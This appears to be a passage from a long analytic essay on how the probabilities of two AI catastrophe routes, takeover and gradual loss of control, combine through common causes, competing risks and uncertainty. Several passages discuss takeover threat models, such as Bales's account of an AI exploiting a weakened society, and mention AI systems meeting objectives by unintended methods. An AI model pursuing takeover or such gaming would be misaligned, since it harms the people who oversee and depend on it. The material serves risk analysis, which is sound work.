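Suppose there is a 50% chance of strong pressure to deploy AI quickly. With the pressure, A has a probability of 19% and B 38%. Without it, A has 1% and B 2%. The averages are still 10% and 20%. Suppose also that A and B are independent once we know whether the pressure is there. The total risk is then:

with pressure: 1 − 0.81 × 0.62 = 49.8%

without pressure: 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 3.0%

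average: 26.4%

The total is below 28% because the two routes now tend to occur in the same futures. Both would run to completion in 3.6% of futures instead of 2%, so fewer futures contain any catastrophe. A forecaster could easily ignore the 1.6-point difference, but someone choosing what to do would still have to take the pressure into account.

| Change | A | B | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
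| None | 10% | 20% | 26.4% |
| Halve A | 5% | 20% | 23.2% |
| Halve B | 10% | 10% | 18.2% |
| Halve the chance of pressure | 5.5% | 11% | 14.7% |
| Remove A | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Remove B | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Remove the pressure | 1% | 2% | 3.0% |

If the budget covers only one of the last three measures, two teams working separately can both miss the best one. The team on A finds that removing A takes 10 points off its route and removing the pressure takes off 9, so it recommends removing A. The team on B finds that removing B takes 20 points off its route and removing the pressure takes off 18, so it recommends removing B. Both teams are right about their own route. But removing A would leave a total risk of 20% and removing B would leave 10%, while removing the pressure, which both teams ranked second, would leave 3%.

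The common cause also makes work on a single route less valuable. Halving A lowered the total risk by 4 points when the routes were independent. With the common cause, it lowers the total by only 3.2 points, because most of the reduction in A occurs in futures with strong pressure, where B is likely to happen anyway.

These results depend on how strong the common cause is, and a nineteenfold effect is extreme. Suppose instead that pressure raises A only from 8% to 12% and B from 16% to 24%. The averages are the same and the total is 27.9%, but removing the pressure now leaves 22.7%, which is more than removing either route would leave. Anyone deciding whether to target a shared cause therefore has to estimate how much it affects the risks and how hard it would be to change.

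That estimate is hard to make for competitive pressure. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that legal liability and the commercial value of reliable systems can counteract this pressure, so researchers have to establish its effect in each setting.

Safeguards can also share causes of failure. If two independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous systems, together they miss 1%. But if both checks rely on the developer's own test results, and those results are wrong, they may miss nearly all the same systems and together still miss close to 10%. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that what safeguards depend on is more informative than how many there are.

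### When one route makes the other more likely

A storm can cut the power lines to two towns at once, or one town's line can fail and overload the other's. The towns tend to lose power together in both cases, but protecting one town's line would also help the other only in the second case. Sienicki and Sienicki call the first case common-mode failure and the second propagation, and warn that correlation alone doesn't show that one failure caused the next.

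One AI harm might lead to others by weakening people's ability to deal with them. In *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tells readers not to treat job losses, manipulation, new weapons and loss of control as competing scenarios, because he expects versions of many of them to happen at the same time. When choosing a risk to work on, he considers its probability, its severity, what he could personally contribute, and its "cascading consequences", meaning how far it would damage our ability to handle later AI risks. An estimate of the harm from mass unemployment that counted only lost wages would leave out these consequences.

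In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) explains how this could happen through a polycrisis, a set of crises that make one another worse. He assumes a world in which no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has insatiable goals. He then describes four ways AI could weaken a society's general ability to respond to problems.

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state.
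- Dealing with AI-assisted attacks could use up money and staff, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks.
- Wealthy people who can buy protection from the harms may see less reason to act.
- Disinformation could make it harder to agree on what the problem is.

A weakened society would be easier to take over. Many sceptics about A doubt that an AI would be capable enough to seize power, or want power enough to try. Bales replies that an AI would need less capability and less desire for power if people had already handed most decisions to AI systems, and that a society in disarray would be slower to notice an attempt and to organise against it. As a historical parallel, he mentions that some think the Spanish found it easier to conquer parts of South America than of North America because power in the south was concentrated, so a single strike could win much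 of it. He claims only that takeover is more plausible during a polycrisis than in isolation, and doesn't offer these points as an independent argument for takeover.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that institutions weaken badly, and that half of those cases lead to a permanent loss of control, so the probability of B is 20%. Suppose also that the probability of A is 17.5% if institutions weaken and 5% if they don't, which averages 10%. Keeping institutions strong then prevents B and also halves the probability of A. Someone who analysed B alone would put the remaining risk from A at 10% instead of 5%. The early stages of B also make A more likely even if B is never completed. In 20% of futures, institutions weaken without a permanent loss of control, and A is three and a half times as likely there as in futures where institutions stay strong.

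Interactions can also reduce risk. Bales allows that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and that a polycrisis might make people warier of takeover. He doubts the extra wariness would leave us better off, because the same crises would make it harder to act on. But he deliberately focuses on scenarios that go badly, so we can't learn from his paper how often one harm would prompt a response that prevents another. Jedlička's complaint that such scenarios leave out resistance also applies here.

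Touzet and colleagues reject methods that simply add up separate failure probabilities, because safety is a property of a whole system. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that expected losses can be added whether or not the events are independent, provided that nobody counts a loss twice and the losses themselves don't change. Suppose a cyberattack has a 10% chance of costing $10 billion, and a disinformation campaign has a 20% chance of costing $20 billion. The expected total is $1 billion + $4 billion = $5 billion, even if the two always happen together.

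The sum changes if the harms interact. Suppose repairs after the cyberattack cost an extra $20 billion when disinformation is also spreading, because people ignore official instructions. If the two events are independent, both happen 2% of the time and the expected total rises to $5.4 billion. If every cyberattack comes with a disinformation campaign, both happen 10% of the time and the expected total rises to $7 billion. So anyone who adds expected losses has to estimate each loss as it would be in the real world, where the other harms may also occur.

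### The first route can hide the other

If an AI takeover kills everyone in 2040, nobody will find out whether humans would have gradually lost control by 2060. Statisticians call such events competing risks and study them mostly in medicine, where a patient who dies of a heart attack can't later die of cancer.

Researchers often want to know how long people would live if doctors could eliminate one cause of death. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, showed that they can't work this out from records of deaths without further assumptions. For each cause, there is an age at which a person would die if that were the only cause. The records contain only the lowest of these ages and the corresponding cause. Tsiatis proved that for any such records, some set of independent risks would have produced exactly the same ones. So researchers can't tell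 from the records alone, however complete, whether the risks are independent.

A smaller example shows why this matters for prevention. Suppose we had records of 100 worlds. A happened first in 8 of them, B happened first in 18, and 74 had no catastrophe. If someone had prevented A, between 18 and 26 worlds would still have ended in catastrophe. The total would be 18 if none of the 8 worlds where A happened first would have gone on to B, and 26 if all of them would, in which case preventing A would have saved nobody. The records are identical either way. Bedford and Meilijson discuss bounds of this sort for a machine with two ways to fail in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*.

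If we assume that A and B are independent and that their rates stay in the same proportion over time, we get 18.8 worlds. This answer fits the records perfectly, but so does every other answer in the range. Tsiatis warned that researchers would assume independence, find that their model fitted the data well, and take the fit as a sign that the model was realistic, although some independent model always fits.

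Wrongly assuming that risks are independent can cause a large error. In an example from Tsiatis, two moderately dependent causes of death have rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per unit of time. The true chance of surviving for 10 units if only the first cause existed is 37%, but a researcher who assumed independence would calculate 14%.

A shared cause is one reason to expect two risks to be dependent. Statistical Horizons' *For causal analysis of competing risks* observes that the death of a spouse probably tells us little about whether the couple would have divorced, but that a death from heart disease may tell us something about the person's risk of cancer if the two diseases share risk factors. In the example with pressure to deploy, if A happens, there is a 95% chance that the pressure was there, so the chance of B is 36% rather than the overall 20%. A world where A would have happened but was prevented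 is therefore in more danger from B than an average world.

Researchers can answer some questions about competing risks from the data alone. In *Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data* (2020), Bakoyannis, Zhang and Yiannoutsos list what can be estimated, including the probability that a given cause strikes first by a given date. In *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989), Heckman and Honoré give conditions under which measured differences between individuals, such as age or blood pressure, let researchers separate the risks. Neither method is much use for a global catastrophe, because there is only one world to observe and no such catastrophe has happened yet. Tsiatis's advice applies better. He thought researchers should study the biology directly, for instance by asking whether people with diseased arteries are more likely to die of pneumonia.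 For AI, that would mean asking whether a government that runs its ministries with AI is easier for a hostile system to take over.

The problem does affect data on smaller AI failures. If a regulator withdraws a chatbot because it leaked private messages, nobody learns whether its users would have come to depend on it for every decision. Counting past incidents by type will therefore understate slow harms if fast ones tend to get systems withdrawn first.

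It also affects how we read forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks A has a 90% chance of happening and would come before B, and that B would have a 50% chance if A didn't happen. Asked how likely B is, she could answer 5%, the chance that it will actually happen, or 50%, the chance that it would happen if someone prevented A. Another forecaster with identical beliefs could give the other answer, and they would seem to disagree by a factor of ten. Someone who wants to know whether B will still need attention if A is prevented needs the 50% figure.

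### When a remedy for one risk feeds another

A measure against one route can also make another worse. Sohl-Dickstein worries that a small group in control of the most advanced AI could impose its interests on everyone else, and he considers releasing AI models openly for anyone to use as one remedy. But open release also gives the models to people who want to misuse them, and he writes that he has no idea whether open release is a good idea in general.

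Both dangers have some support. Bales thinks that concentrated power makes a gradual loss of control more likely, which suggests that wider access might reduce B. He also thinks future language models might help terrorist groups develop biological weapons they couldn't otherwise make. Sienicki and Sienicki regard neither concentrated nor wide access as automatically safe, because concentrated access can give a few organisations too much authority and wide access makes powerful systems harder to monitor.

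Add misuse as a third route with a probability of 5%, and assume for simplicity that all three routes are independent and equally bad. The total probability of failure is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 31.6%. Now suppose open release lowers B from 20% to 15% and leaves A unchanged. If it also raises misuse to 8%, the total falls to 29.6% and open release is worthwhile. If it raises misuse to 15%, the total rises to 35.0%. The total stays the same if misuse rises to about 10.6%.

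In all of these cases, an analyst who studied only B would recommend open release and an analyst who studied only misuse would oppose it, even if both could describe their own route perfectly. The assumed fall in B is also uncertain, because open release might increase competition between firms, which would push them to hand over more decisions to AI.

To decide on open release, we have to compare the reduction in B with the increase in misuse, so we can no longer work on both routes without ranking them. If the two outcomes differ in severity, we also have to estimate how much worse one is than the other.

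Sometimes a different measure avoids the conflict. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests helping more responsible organisations to develop advanced AI, which might spread power without giving the models to everyone, though he admits that this has its own risks. Before anyone compares the two harms, it would be worth asking whether another measure would reduce one with a smaller increase in the other.

### What risk models can represent

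Engineers in other industries have long dealt with connected risks. They use probabilistic risk assessment to trace the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how severe each would be. The method became prominent during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to find the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, think fault trees can be insufficient for AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the results. A modern neural network doesn't divide into parts like these, and it may fail in a way the tree doesn't include, for example by meeting its objective through a method its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to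 modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They add that minor risks can combine and grow in ways that studying components in isolation would not reveal.

A fault tree can represent a common cause if the analyst puts the same event, such as pressure to deploy, under both A and B and treats it as a single event when calculating the total. It can't represent a failure that the analyst hasn't thought of, which is a different problem from dependence. Wisakanto and colleagues try to find more of these failures by working forwards from what an AI system can do and backwards from possible harms.

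They also replace exact probabilities with broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is so little data. The totals of 26.4% and 28% fall in the same band, between 10% and 100%. The 3.0% that remains after removing the pressure is one band lower. So an assessor who uses bands needn't worry about small errors from assuming independence, but can still see the effect of a strong common cause.

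Touzet and colleagues describe two tools that represent dependence directly. One is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a probability given its causes. In the common-cause example, arrows run from the pressure to A and B. The network needs five probabilities: 50% for the pressure, 19% for A with the pressure and 1% without it, and 38% for B with the pressure and 2% without it. Setting the probability of the pressure to zero immediately gives the 3.0%.

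The other tool, a copula, joins separate probabilities by describing how strongly the events go together, but not why. For two yes-or-no events like A and B, it only has to supply the chance that both happen, here 3.6%, which gives the correct total of 10% + 20% − 3.6% = 26.4%. But we can't use it to predict what would happen if somebody removed the pressure, because the same overlap could have come from weakened institutions or from some other connection. That prediction requires a model that includes causes, such as a Bayesian network. Touzet and colleagues note that the arrows in such a network are a strong assumption and hard to check.

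These tools can't supply the numbers, and nobody has good ones for AI. Sienicki and Sienicki write down a function that would combine the risks from misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition, and insist that these risks are neither mutually exclusive nor independent. They leave the function unspecified because combining the risks would require compatible measures and an explicit account of how the risks overlap. Leaving it unspecified is more honest than multiplying four guesses, but it means a grantmaker can't use the function to calculate the combined risk.

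### When separate analysis is enough

Whether the connections matter depends on what the analysis is for. Someone who wants to know how a takeover could unfold can study A alone, as long as they consider what state the world would be in when it began. Someone who wants a rough total can also rely largely on separate estimates, because the total for A and B is between 20% and 30% however the two depend on each other.

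Choosing between measures requires much more. The table lists the conditions under which separate analyses are enough to make that choice, and what to add if a condition fails.

| Separate analyses are enough if | Otherwise, add |
|---|---|
| No cause that people could change has a large effect on both routes | An estimate of both routes with and without that cause |
| Progress along one route doesn't change the probability or severity of the other | An estimate of the second route at each stage of the first |
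| Each estimate assumes that someone has prevented the other route, and the chance of both happening is known | Evidence about mechanisms, or a range covering every possible overlap |
| Each measure affects only one route | An estimate of the measure's effect on every route, and an exchange rate if the harms differ in severity |

Few pairs of AI risks will meet all four conditions, and modelling every connection soon becomes impractical. Ten routes form 45 pairs, and each pair could be connected in several ways. It is easier to start from the measures people could take and list their effects in a table, with a row for each measure and a column for each route. Five measures and ten routes give 50 effects to estimate, many of them close to zero, and each specialist can fill in the column for one route. The table might show that reducing competitive pressure would lower the risk from several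 routes, and that open release would lower the risk from one route and increase the risk from another. The specialists would still have to agree on what to assume about the other routes.

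## What uncertainty about the size of a risk changes

Specialists who fill in such a table will be surer of some figures than of others. One might put B at 20% because she thinks the evidence clearly supports that figure, while another might put it at 20% because he thinks B's risk level is equally likely to be 5% or 35%. In most comparisons with A, his uncertainty is not a reason to be more cautious about B or to discount it, though there are exceptions.

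### What a probability of a probability can mean

*Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013) explains why it is not obvious what a 50% chance of a 35% chance could mean. Once we see whether an event has happened, its probability becomes 0 or 1, so no observation could confirm that it used to be 35%. If a probability is instead a person's degree of belief, she has only one degree of belief in the event at a time, and it is unclear what it would mean for her to be 50% sure of it.

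Pearl's answer comes from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. A probability of a probability describes how our belief would change if we learned something. Suppose a dishonest gambler made a coin in his basement. There is an 80% chance that the coin is fair, a 10% chance that he loaded it to land heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance that he loaded it to land heads 40% of the time. The probability of heads is 50%, the same as for an ordinary coin, but it could move to 40% or 60% if the gambler confessed how he had loaded it. The variance of this probability, which is its average squared distance from the mean, is 0.1 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.002. For a coin from your own pocket, the variance is almost zero.

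More information can increase the variance. If we learn that the gambler loaded the coin, but not which way, the probability of heads stays at 50% but the variance rises to 0.01.

B's risk level is a probability of this kind, since it depends on a fact we don't yet know. We have to specify the fact because, as de Finetti warned, a clever choice can produce any spread. If the fact is the whole history of the next century, B's level is either 0% or 100%, and its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, the highest possible for a mean of 20%. The variance is zero if the fact is tomorrow's weather, which is unrelated to the risk.

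Pearl narrows the choice of facts by ruling out consequences of the event. If a hidden bell will ring when the coin lands heads, we could learn the result by listening for it, but the bell's existence makes nobody less sure that the chance of heads is 50%. Similarly, we can define B's level by how willing courts and voters are to resist AI, but not by whether parliament is empty in 2080, because an empty parliament would be a consequence of the event.

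Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum debated in 2022 whether probabilities of probabilities make sense. One thought they were meaningless because they immediately collapse into a single probability. If there is a 40% chance that Joe Biden has a 70% chance of re-election, and a 60% chance that he has a 45% chance, then his chance is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 45% = 55%. Another replied that they make sense if you specify what they are about. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is so easy to align that the risk is 1%, and a 50% chance that it is so hard that the risk is 99%. The overall risk is 50%, but extra safety work would probably achieve little in either case. The first commenter partly agreed, but asked how this differed from an even chance that the risk is 27% or 73%, which also averages 50%. A third suspected that probabilities of probabilities only make sense for things like biased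 coins, which have a physical chance that we may not know.

De Finetti's account answers the third commenter because it requires only a fact that we could learn, not a physical chance. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) adds that standard probability theory already covers such statements, treating them as averages that depend on a further fact. De Finetti's account also answers the question about 27% and 73%, because there the fact would change our belief much less.

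But we can't tell from the spread alone how much good our efforts could do. Another commenter showed this with a ball drawn from one of two urns, where the overall chance of a dangerous ball is 10%. We have a 90% chance of getting an urn with a 0.1% risk and a 10% chance of getting one with a 99.1% risk. If we can only influence the draw from the urn, there may be little we can do, because the result is nearly settled once we have the urn. If we can influence which urn we get, we may be able to remove almost the whole risk. For AI, nobody can change how hard alignment is, but people can strengthen institutions. So a wide spread could be a reason to give up or to act, depending on whether we can change the thing we are uncertain about.

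### A single event depends only on the mean

Imagine 1,000 futures in which B's level is 5% in half and 35% in the other half. Humans lose control in 25 of the first 500 and 175 of the rest, or 200 in total. They would also lose control in 200 if B's level were 20% in all 1,000. Pearl points out that a rational person betting on a single event would bet the same way in both cases. *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) concludes more generally that if there is only one kind of probability, it must be the one we use to calculate expectations and make decisions.

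So the two specialists should treat B as equally large, and both should treat it as twice as probable as A. Someone with only an imprecise probability for B couldn't do this.

The severity must also be the same at every level. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 1. Disempowerment counts as 0.4 if institutions are strong and B's level is 5%, and as 0.8 if they are weak and B's level is 35%. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.15. Multiplying the mean level by the mean severity gives 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12, which is too low because disempowerment is worse in the futures where it is more likely.

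### Two routes and their covariance

Uncertainty about the levels may change the total risk from A and B, depending on how the two levels are related. Let u be the level of A and v the level of B, with means a and b, and suppose that A and B would be independent if we knew both levels.

1. If we knew the levels, the chance of avoiding both routes would be (1 − u)(1 − v).
2. We don't know them, so we take the mean, which is 1 − a − b + the mean of uv.
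3. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. So the mean of uv is ab + covariance.
4. The chance of avoiding both is therefore (1 − a)(1 − b) + covariance.

This gives:

total risk = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) − covariance

In the earlier example with pressure to deploy, the covariance is (0.19 × 0.38 + 0.01 × 0.02)/2 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0162, which lowers the total from 28% to 26.4%, as before.

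The formula doesn't include the variance of either level, so uncertainty about either route changes the total only if the levels tend to move together or in opposite directions. The table shows this with the means held at 10% and 20%.

| A's level | B's level | Relation between the levels | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | Both fixed | 28% |
| 1% or 19% | 5% or 35% | Unrelated | 28% |
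| 1% or 19% | 5% or 35% | Both high or both low | 26.65% |
| 1% or 19% | 5% or 35% | One high when the other is low | 29.35% |

The variances still limit the covariance, which can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), here 0.09 × 0.15 = 0.0135. If we knew A's level exactly, the covariance would be zero, however unsure we were about B.

The same covariance raises the chance that both routes would run to completion. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), on the reliability of multi-agent AI systems, proves that when covariance is positive, assuming independence overestimates the chance of at least one failure and underestimates the chance of a joint failure. For A and B, pressure to deploy barely changed the total but nearly doubled the chance of both. Joint failure matters most when one safeguard backs up another, so assuming independence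 could make an estimate of how well two safeguards protect us badly wrong, even though it hardly affects the total for A and B.

The covariance can also be negative. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) describes a model by Littlewood and Miller of programs written with different methods. If one method produces programs that tend to fail on inputs the other method's programs handle well, programs from the two methods will fail together less often than if their failures were independent. This makes a pair of backups more reliable, but it raises the chance that at least one of two routes leads to catastrophe, because the futures that are safer from one route are more exposed to the other. Strict central control of AI might have this effect if it made a sudden takeover less likely but took decisions away from ordinary people.

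With three or more routes, each level still appears only once in the product, so its own variance still doesn't affect the total. But the covariances of the pairs are no longer enough to calculate the total, because it also depends on how often three or more levels are high together.

### Probably larger and larger in expectation

Suppose we know that A's level is 10%, while B's level has a 90% chance of being 1% and a 10% chance of being 91%. B's mean level is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%, so if the outcomes are equally bad, the two risks are equal in expectation. Yet A is probably the larger risk, because there is a 90% chance that B's level is only 1%.

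These two comparisons can also give opposite answers. Let B's level be 1% with probability 0.8 and 96% with probability 0.2, so that its mean is 20%, as in the working pair. There is still an 80% chance that A is larger, but B is twice as large in expectation. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore disagree about which risk is greater, if one relies on the most likely level and the other on the mean.

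The mean is the right guide for choosing which risk to remove. Someone who can prevent only one of these routes, and won't learn B's level first, should prevent B, because that avoids a catastrophe in 20% of futures instead of 10%. If she later learns B's level, it will probably turn out to have been only 1%. That wouldn't make her choice a mistake, because she had to choose without knowing the level.

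Judging which risk is "probably larger" also can't be used to rank risks. Suppose three routes to failure have risk levels that depend on which of three equally likely facts is true.

| | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Fact 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Route 2 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Route 3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |

Route 1 has a higher risk than route 2 in two cases out of three, route 2 has a higher risk than route 3 in two out of three, and route 3 has a higher risk than route 1 in two out of three. Each route is therefore probably riskier than the next, in a circle, even though all three have an expected risk of 20%.

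### Whether we probably live in a low-risk world

Froolow's *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022) applies this kind of reasoning to AI takeover. Froolow, a health economist, entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that wanted to know whether its estimates of AI risk were wrong. He surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk. Of these respondents, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. They all gave probabilities for six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's chain, from the invention of AGI to a catastrophe in which AI is out of control.

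Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer for the first step, another random respondent's answer for the second, and so on, then multiplied the six answers together. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who used it to argue that the absence of visible aliens is less surprising than it seems. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and around 5% had a risk of 50% or more. Froolow concluded that we more likely than not live in a world with a risk below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

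That 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate one from n probabilities, we turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the odds, take the nth root, and turn the result back into a probability. For 1% and 50%, the odds are 1/99 and 1, and the square root of their product is about 0.1, which is a probability of about 9%. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 25.5%.

Froolow contrasts the 1.6% with a figure of 18.7%, which he describes as the estimate without uncertainty. He explains in the comments that he took the geometric mean of the odds for each of the six questions separately, then multiplied the six results. So the 18.7% is not an average of the respondents' overall estimates, and several other figures can be calculated from the same survey.

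| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the geometric mean of odds for each question, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Take the arithmetic mean for each question, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Mix answers from different people, multiply, take the arithmetic mean | 9.7% |
| Mix answers from different people, multiply, take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
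| Multiply each person's own answers, take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

The two 9.7% figures agree because the mean of a product equals the product of the means when the factors are independent. Simulating the uncertainty therefore did not change the arithmetic mean. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came from averaging in a different way and at a different stage.

#### Which average to use

Several commenters objected that decisions should use the arithmetic mean, 9.7%. One pointed out that Froolow's results give a 7.6% chance of living in a world with a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7% to the overall risk, so the overall risk can't be 1.6%.

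Another commenter described a bet on two coins that you win only if both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with even odds. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and the arithmetic mean of the two is 25%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the expected gain is 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5, so the bet is worth taking. The geometric mean of odds gives a chance of about 9%, which would lead you to refuse the bet.

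The geometric mean is better suited to combining different people's forecasts of the same event. According to one commenter, it outperformed the arithmetic mean in two large tests of this. Froolow's data are people's forecasts, and he defended the geometric mean on this ground, though not strongly. But he also describes the simulated figures as risks in worlds we might live in. If they are, the rules of probability require the arithmetic mean. Nuclear engineers reached a similar practice for their own reasons. Deng (2018) notes that risk assessors often prefer the mean because it usually corresponds to a high quantile, meaning that most of the possible values lie below it.

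Even 9.7% may be too low as a summary of the survey, because mixing the answers assumes that someone pessimistic about one step is no more likely to be pessimistic about the next. One commenter imagined two forecasters, Aida, who gives 10% to each of the six steps, and Bjorn, who gives 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If we mix their answers at random, the mean falls to 0.545⁶, or about 2.6%, because most mixtures include at least one of Aida's low figures. Aida and Bjorn probably disagree because they have different views of how AI works, so a world in which each is right about half the steps is less plausible than one in which either is right about all six. The survey shows some of this effect, with a mean of 17.3% when each person's answers stay together. Froolow recognises that correlated answers are the most serious weakness of his method.

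A further objection is that disagreement between people doesn't show how uncertain each person is. Someone who thinks the outcome depends on a coin toss in 2040 will give a risk of 50%, and so will someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. With only one number from each person, Froolow's simulations would be the same if all his respondents were like the first person or all were like the second.

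Froolow replies that his main point is about the spread, not the 1.6%. He gives the example of someone who buys a house with a 10% annual risk of fire, then meets a builder who says that houses wired by Smith have a 50% risk and the others have 1%. Precautions suited to a 10% risk are wrong for both kinds of house, so the buyer should find out who did the wiring. This is a good point if someone can find out. But the value of finding out is a separate question from the size of the risk, and until the buyer knows who did the wiring, the chance of a fire next year is still 10%.

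### How the gates skew the levels

Low-risk worlds are common in Froolow's simulations partly because he uses an AND gate, which multiplies the probabilities of the steps. One low probability therefore keeps the risk low, however high the others are. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. Each probability has a mean of 50%, so the mean risk is 12.5%. The actual risk is 72.9% if all three probabilities are high, which happens one time in eight, and at most 8.1% otherwise. So there is a 7 in 8 chance that the risk is below its mean.

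If survival requires three such steps instead, the same calculation applies to the chance of survival. The mean risk is 87.5%, and there is a 7 in 8 chance that the actual risk is at least 91.9%. Someone using this model could conclude that we probably live in a high-risk world. A commenter who thought AI risk had more of an OR structure made this objection. He guessed that using the same survey method with such a model would give much higher probabilities, which he thought would be overestimates too.

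Joining several routes to failure with an OR gate has a similar effect, because a single high probability largely determines the total. If five independent routes have a 1% probability each and a sixth has 60%, the total is 1 − 0.99⁵ × 0.4 = 62%. Adding another low-probability route would hardly change this.

Froolow answered that a model's structure should match the world's, and that people who prefer an OR structure should publish their own model with numbers. Carlsmith's model was the only suitable one he had found. He also tried merging some of the steps to leave four, which made very low risks less common but hardly changed the geometric mean. Removing the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question had a much larger effect, raising the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to about 7%. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on a few respondents who thought some step very unlikely.

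We should be suspicious of any claim that risk A or B is "probably small" if it comes from a long chain of uncertain steps. The claim may be correct, but it describes the shape of the distribution more than the mean, and we need the mean to compare A with B.

### Why hard-to-analyse risks look large

Some risks seem large mainly because nobody has been able to show that they are small. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Garfinkel (2022) observes that the existential risks people worry about most also tend to be the hardest to analyse. For example, Ord ranks unaligned AI and engineered pandemics above nuclear war and climate change in *The Precipice*.

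1. When people first hear of a possible threat to human survival, it can be reasonable to give it a probability of around 10%.
2. If they could understand it much better, there is about a 90% chance that they would become less worried.
3. They can come to understand some risks much better, but not others.
4. So the risks that still worry them will mostly be the ones they can't analyse.

Suppose that ten risks are easy to analyse and ten are hard, and that each has a 90% chance of being 1% and a 10% chance of being 91%. The expected level of all twenty is therefore 10%. After some research, we would expect nine of the easy risks to fall to 1% and one to rise to 91%, while the hard ones all stay at 10%. If we then listed every risk above 5%, ten of the eleven would be hard to analyse, although the two groups were equally dangerous at the start.

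The risks of climate change are much easier to analyse than those of AI. Researchers have climate models they can test, and records of how past changes in temperature affected humans and other species. For AI, they have to rely on analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of present systems, which may differ greatly from future ones.

People may still be right to worry more about AI. Garfinkel thinks someone can coherently believe that a clearer view would probably make AI seem less dangerous and still treat it as the larger risk for now, because a clearer view might also make it seem much worse. In the example, the hard risks have a probability of 10% on the evidence available. Someone who lowered that to 1% because research usually does so would be ignoring the one case in ten in which it doesn't.

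The case for A relies more on theory than the case for B, so more of A's 10% may reflect a first reaction, and better analysis would probably lower it. But B is also hard to analyse. Nobody chose the spread of farming or the rise of the modern state, so it is unclear how much control people have now, and researchers have to settle that before they can measure a loss of control. If both figures are honest averages over our uncertainty, we can compare them directly, whichever risk is harder to study.

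The argument does give us a reason to ask what probability each estimate started from. Evidence about a hard-to-analyse risk can't change anyone's estimate much, so two people who start at 50% and 1% may stay far apart. Evidence about an easier risk would bring them together. When estimates of A differ as much as Carlsmith's and Soares's do, part of the gap may come from different starting probabilities that neither side has defended.

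### When the estimate itself may be wrong

The levels so far have depended on facts about the world, but an estimate can also be wrong because the reasoning behind it is flawed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes uncertainty about the numbers in a model, about the model itself, and about whether the analysis is complete. Froolow's simulations address only the first.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report on a risk can only give the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. To get the probability we need, we have to add the chance that the argument is flawed:

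P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

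A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The error may be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old because physicists didn't yet know that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

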